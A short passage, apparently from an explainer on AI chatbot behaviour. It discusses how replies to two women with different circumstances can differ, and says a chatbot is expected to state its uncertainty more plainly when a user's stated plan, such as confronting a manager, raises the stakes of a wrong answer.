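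The rest of the reply can differ, because the worker needs help with her rent and her neighbour doesn't. A mistake could also harm one woman more than the other, and OpenAI asks models to be more explicit about uncertainty when a wrong answer could do serious harm. If either woman says she is about to stop applying for jobs or confront a manager, the chatbot should spell out how little it knows before she acts. Her stated plan is enough to justify this, so the chatbot doesn't have to guess how vulnerable she is.
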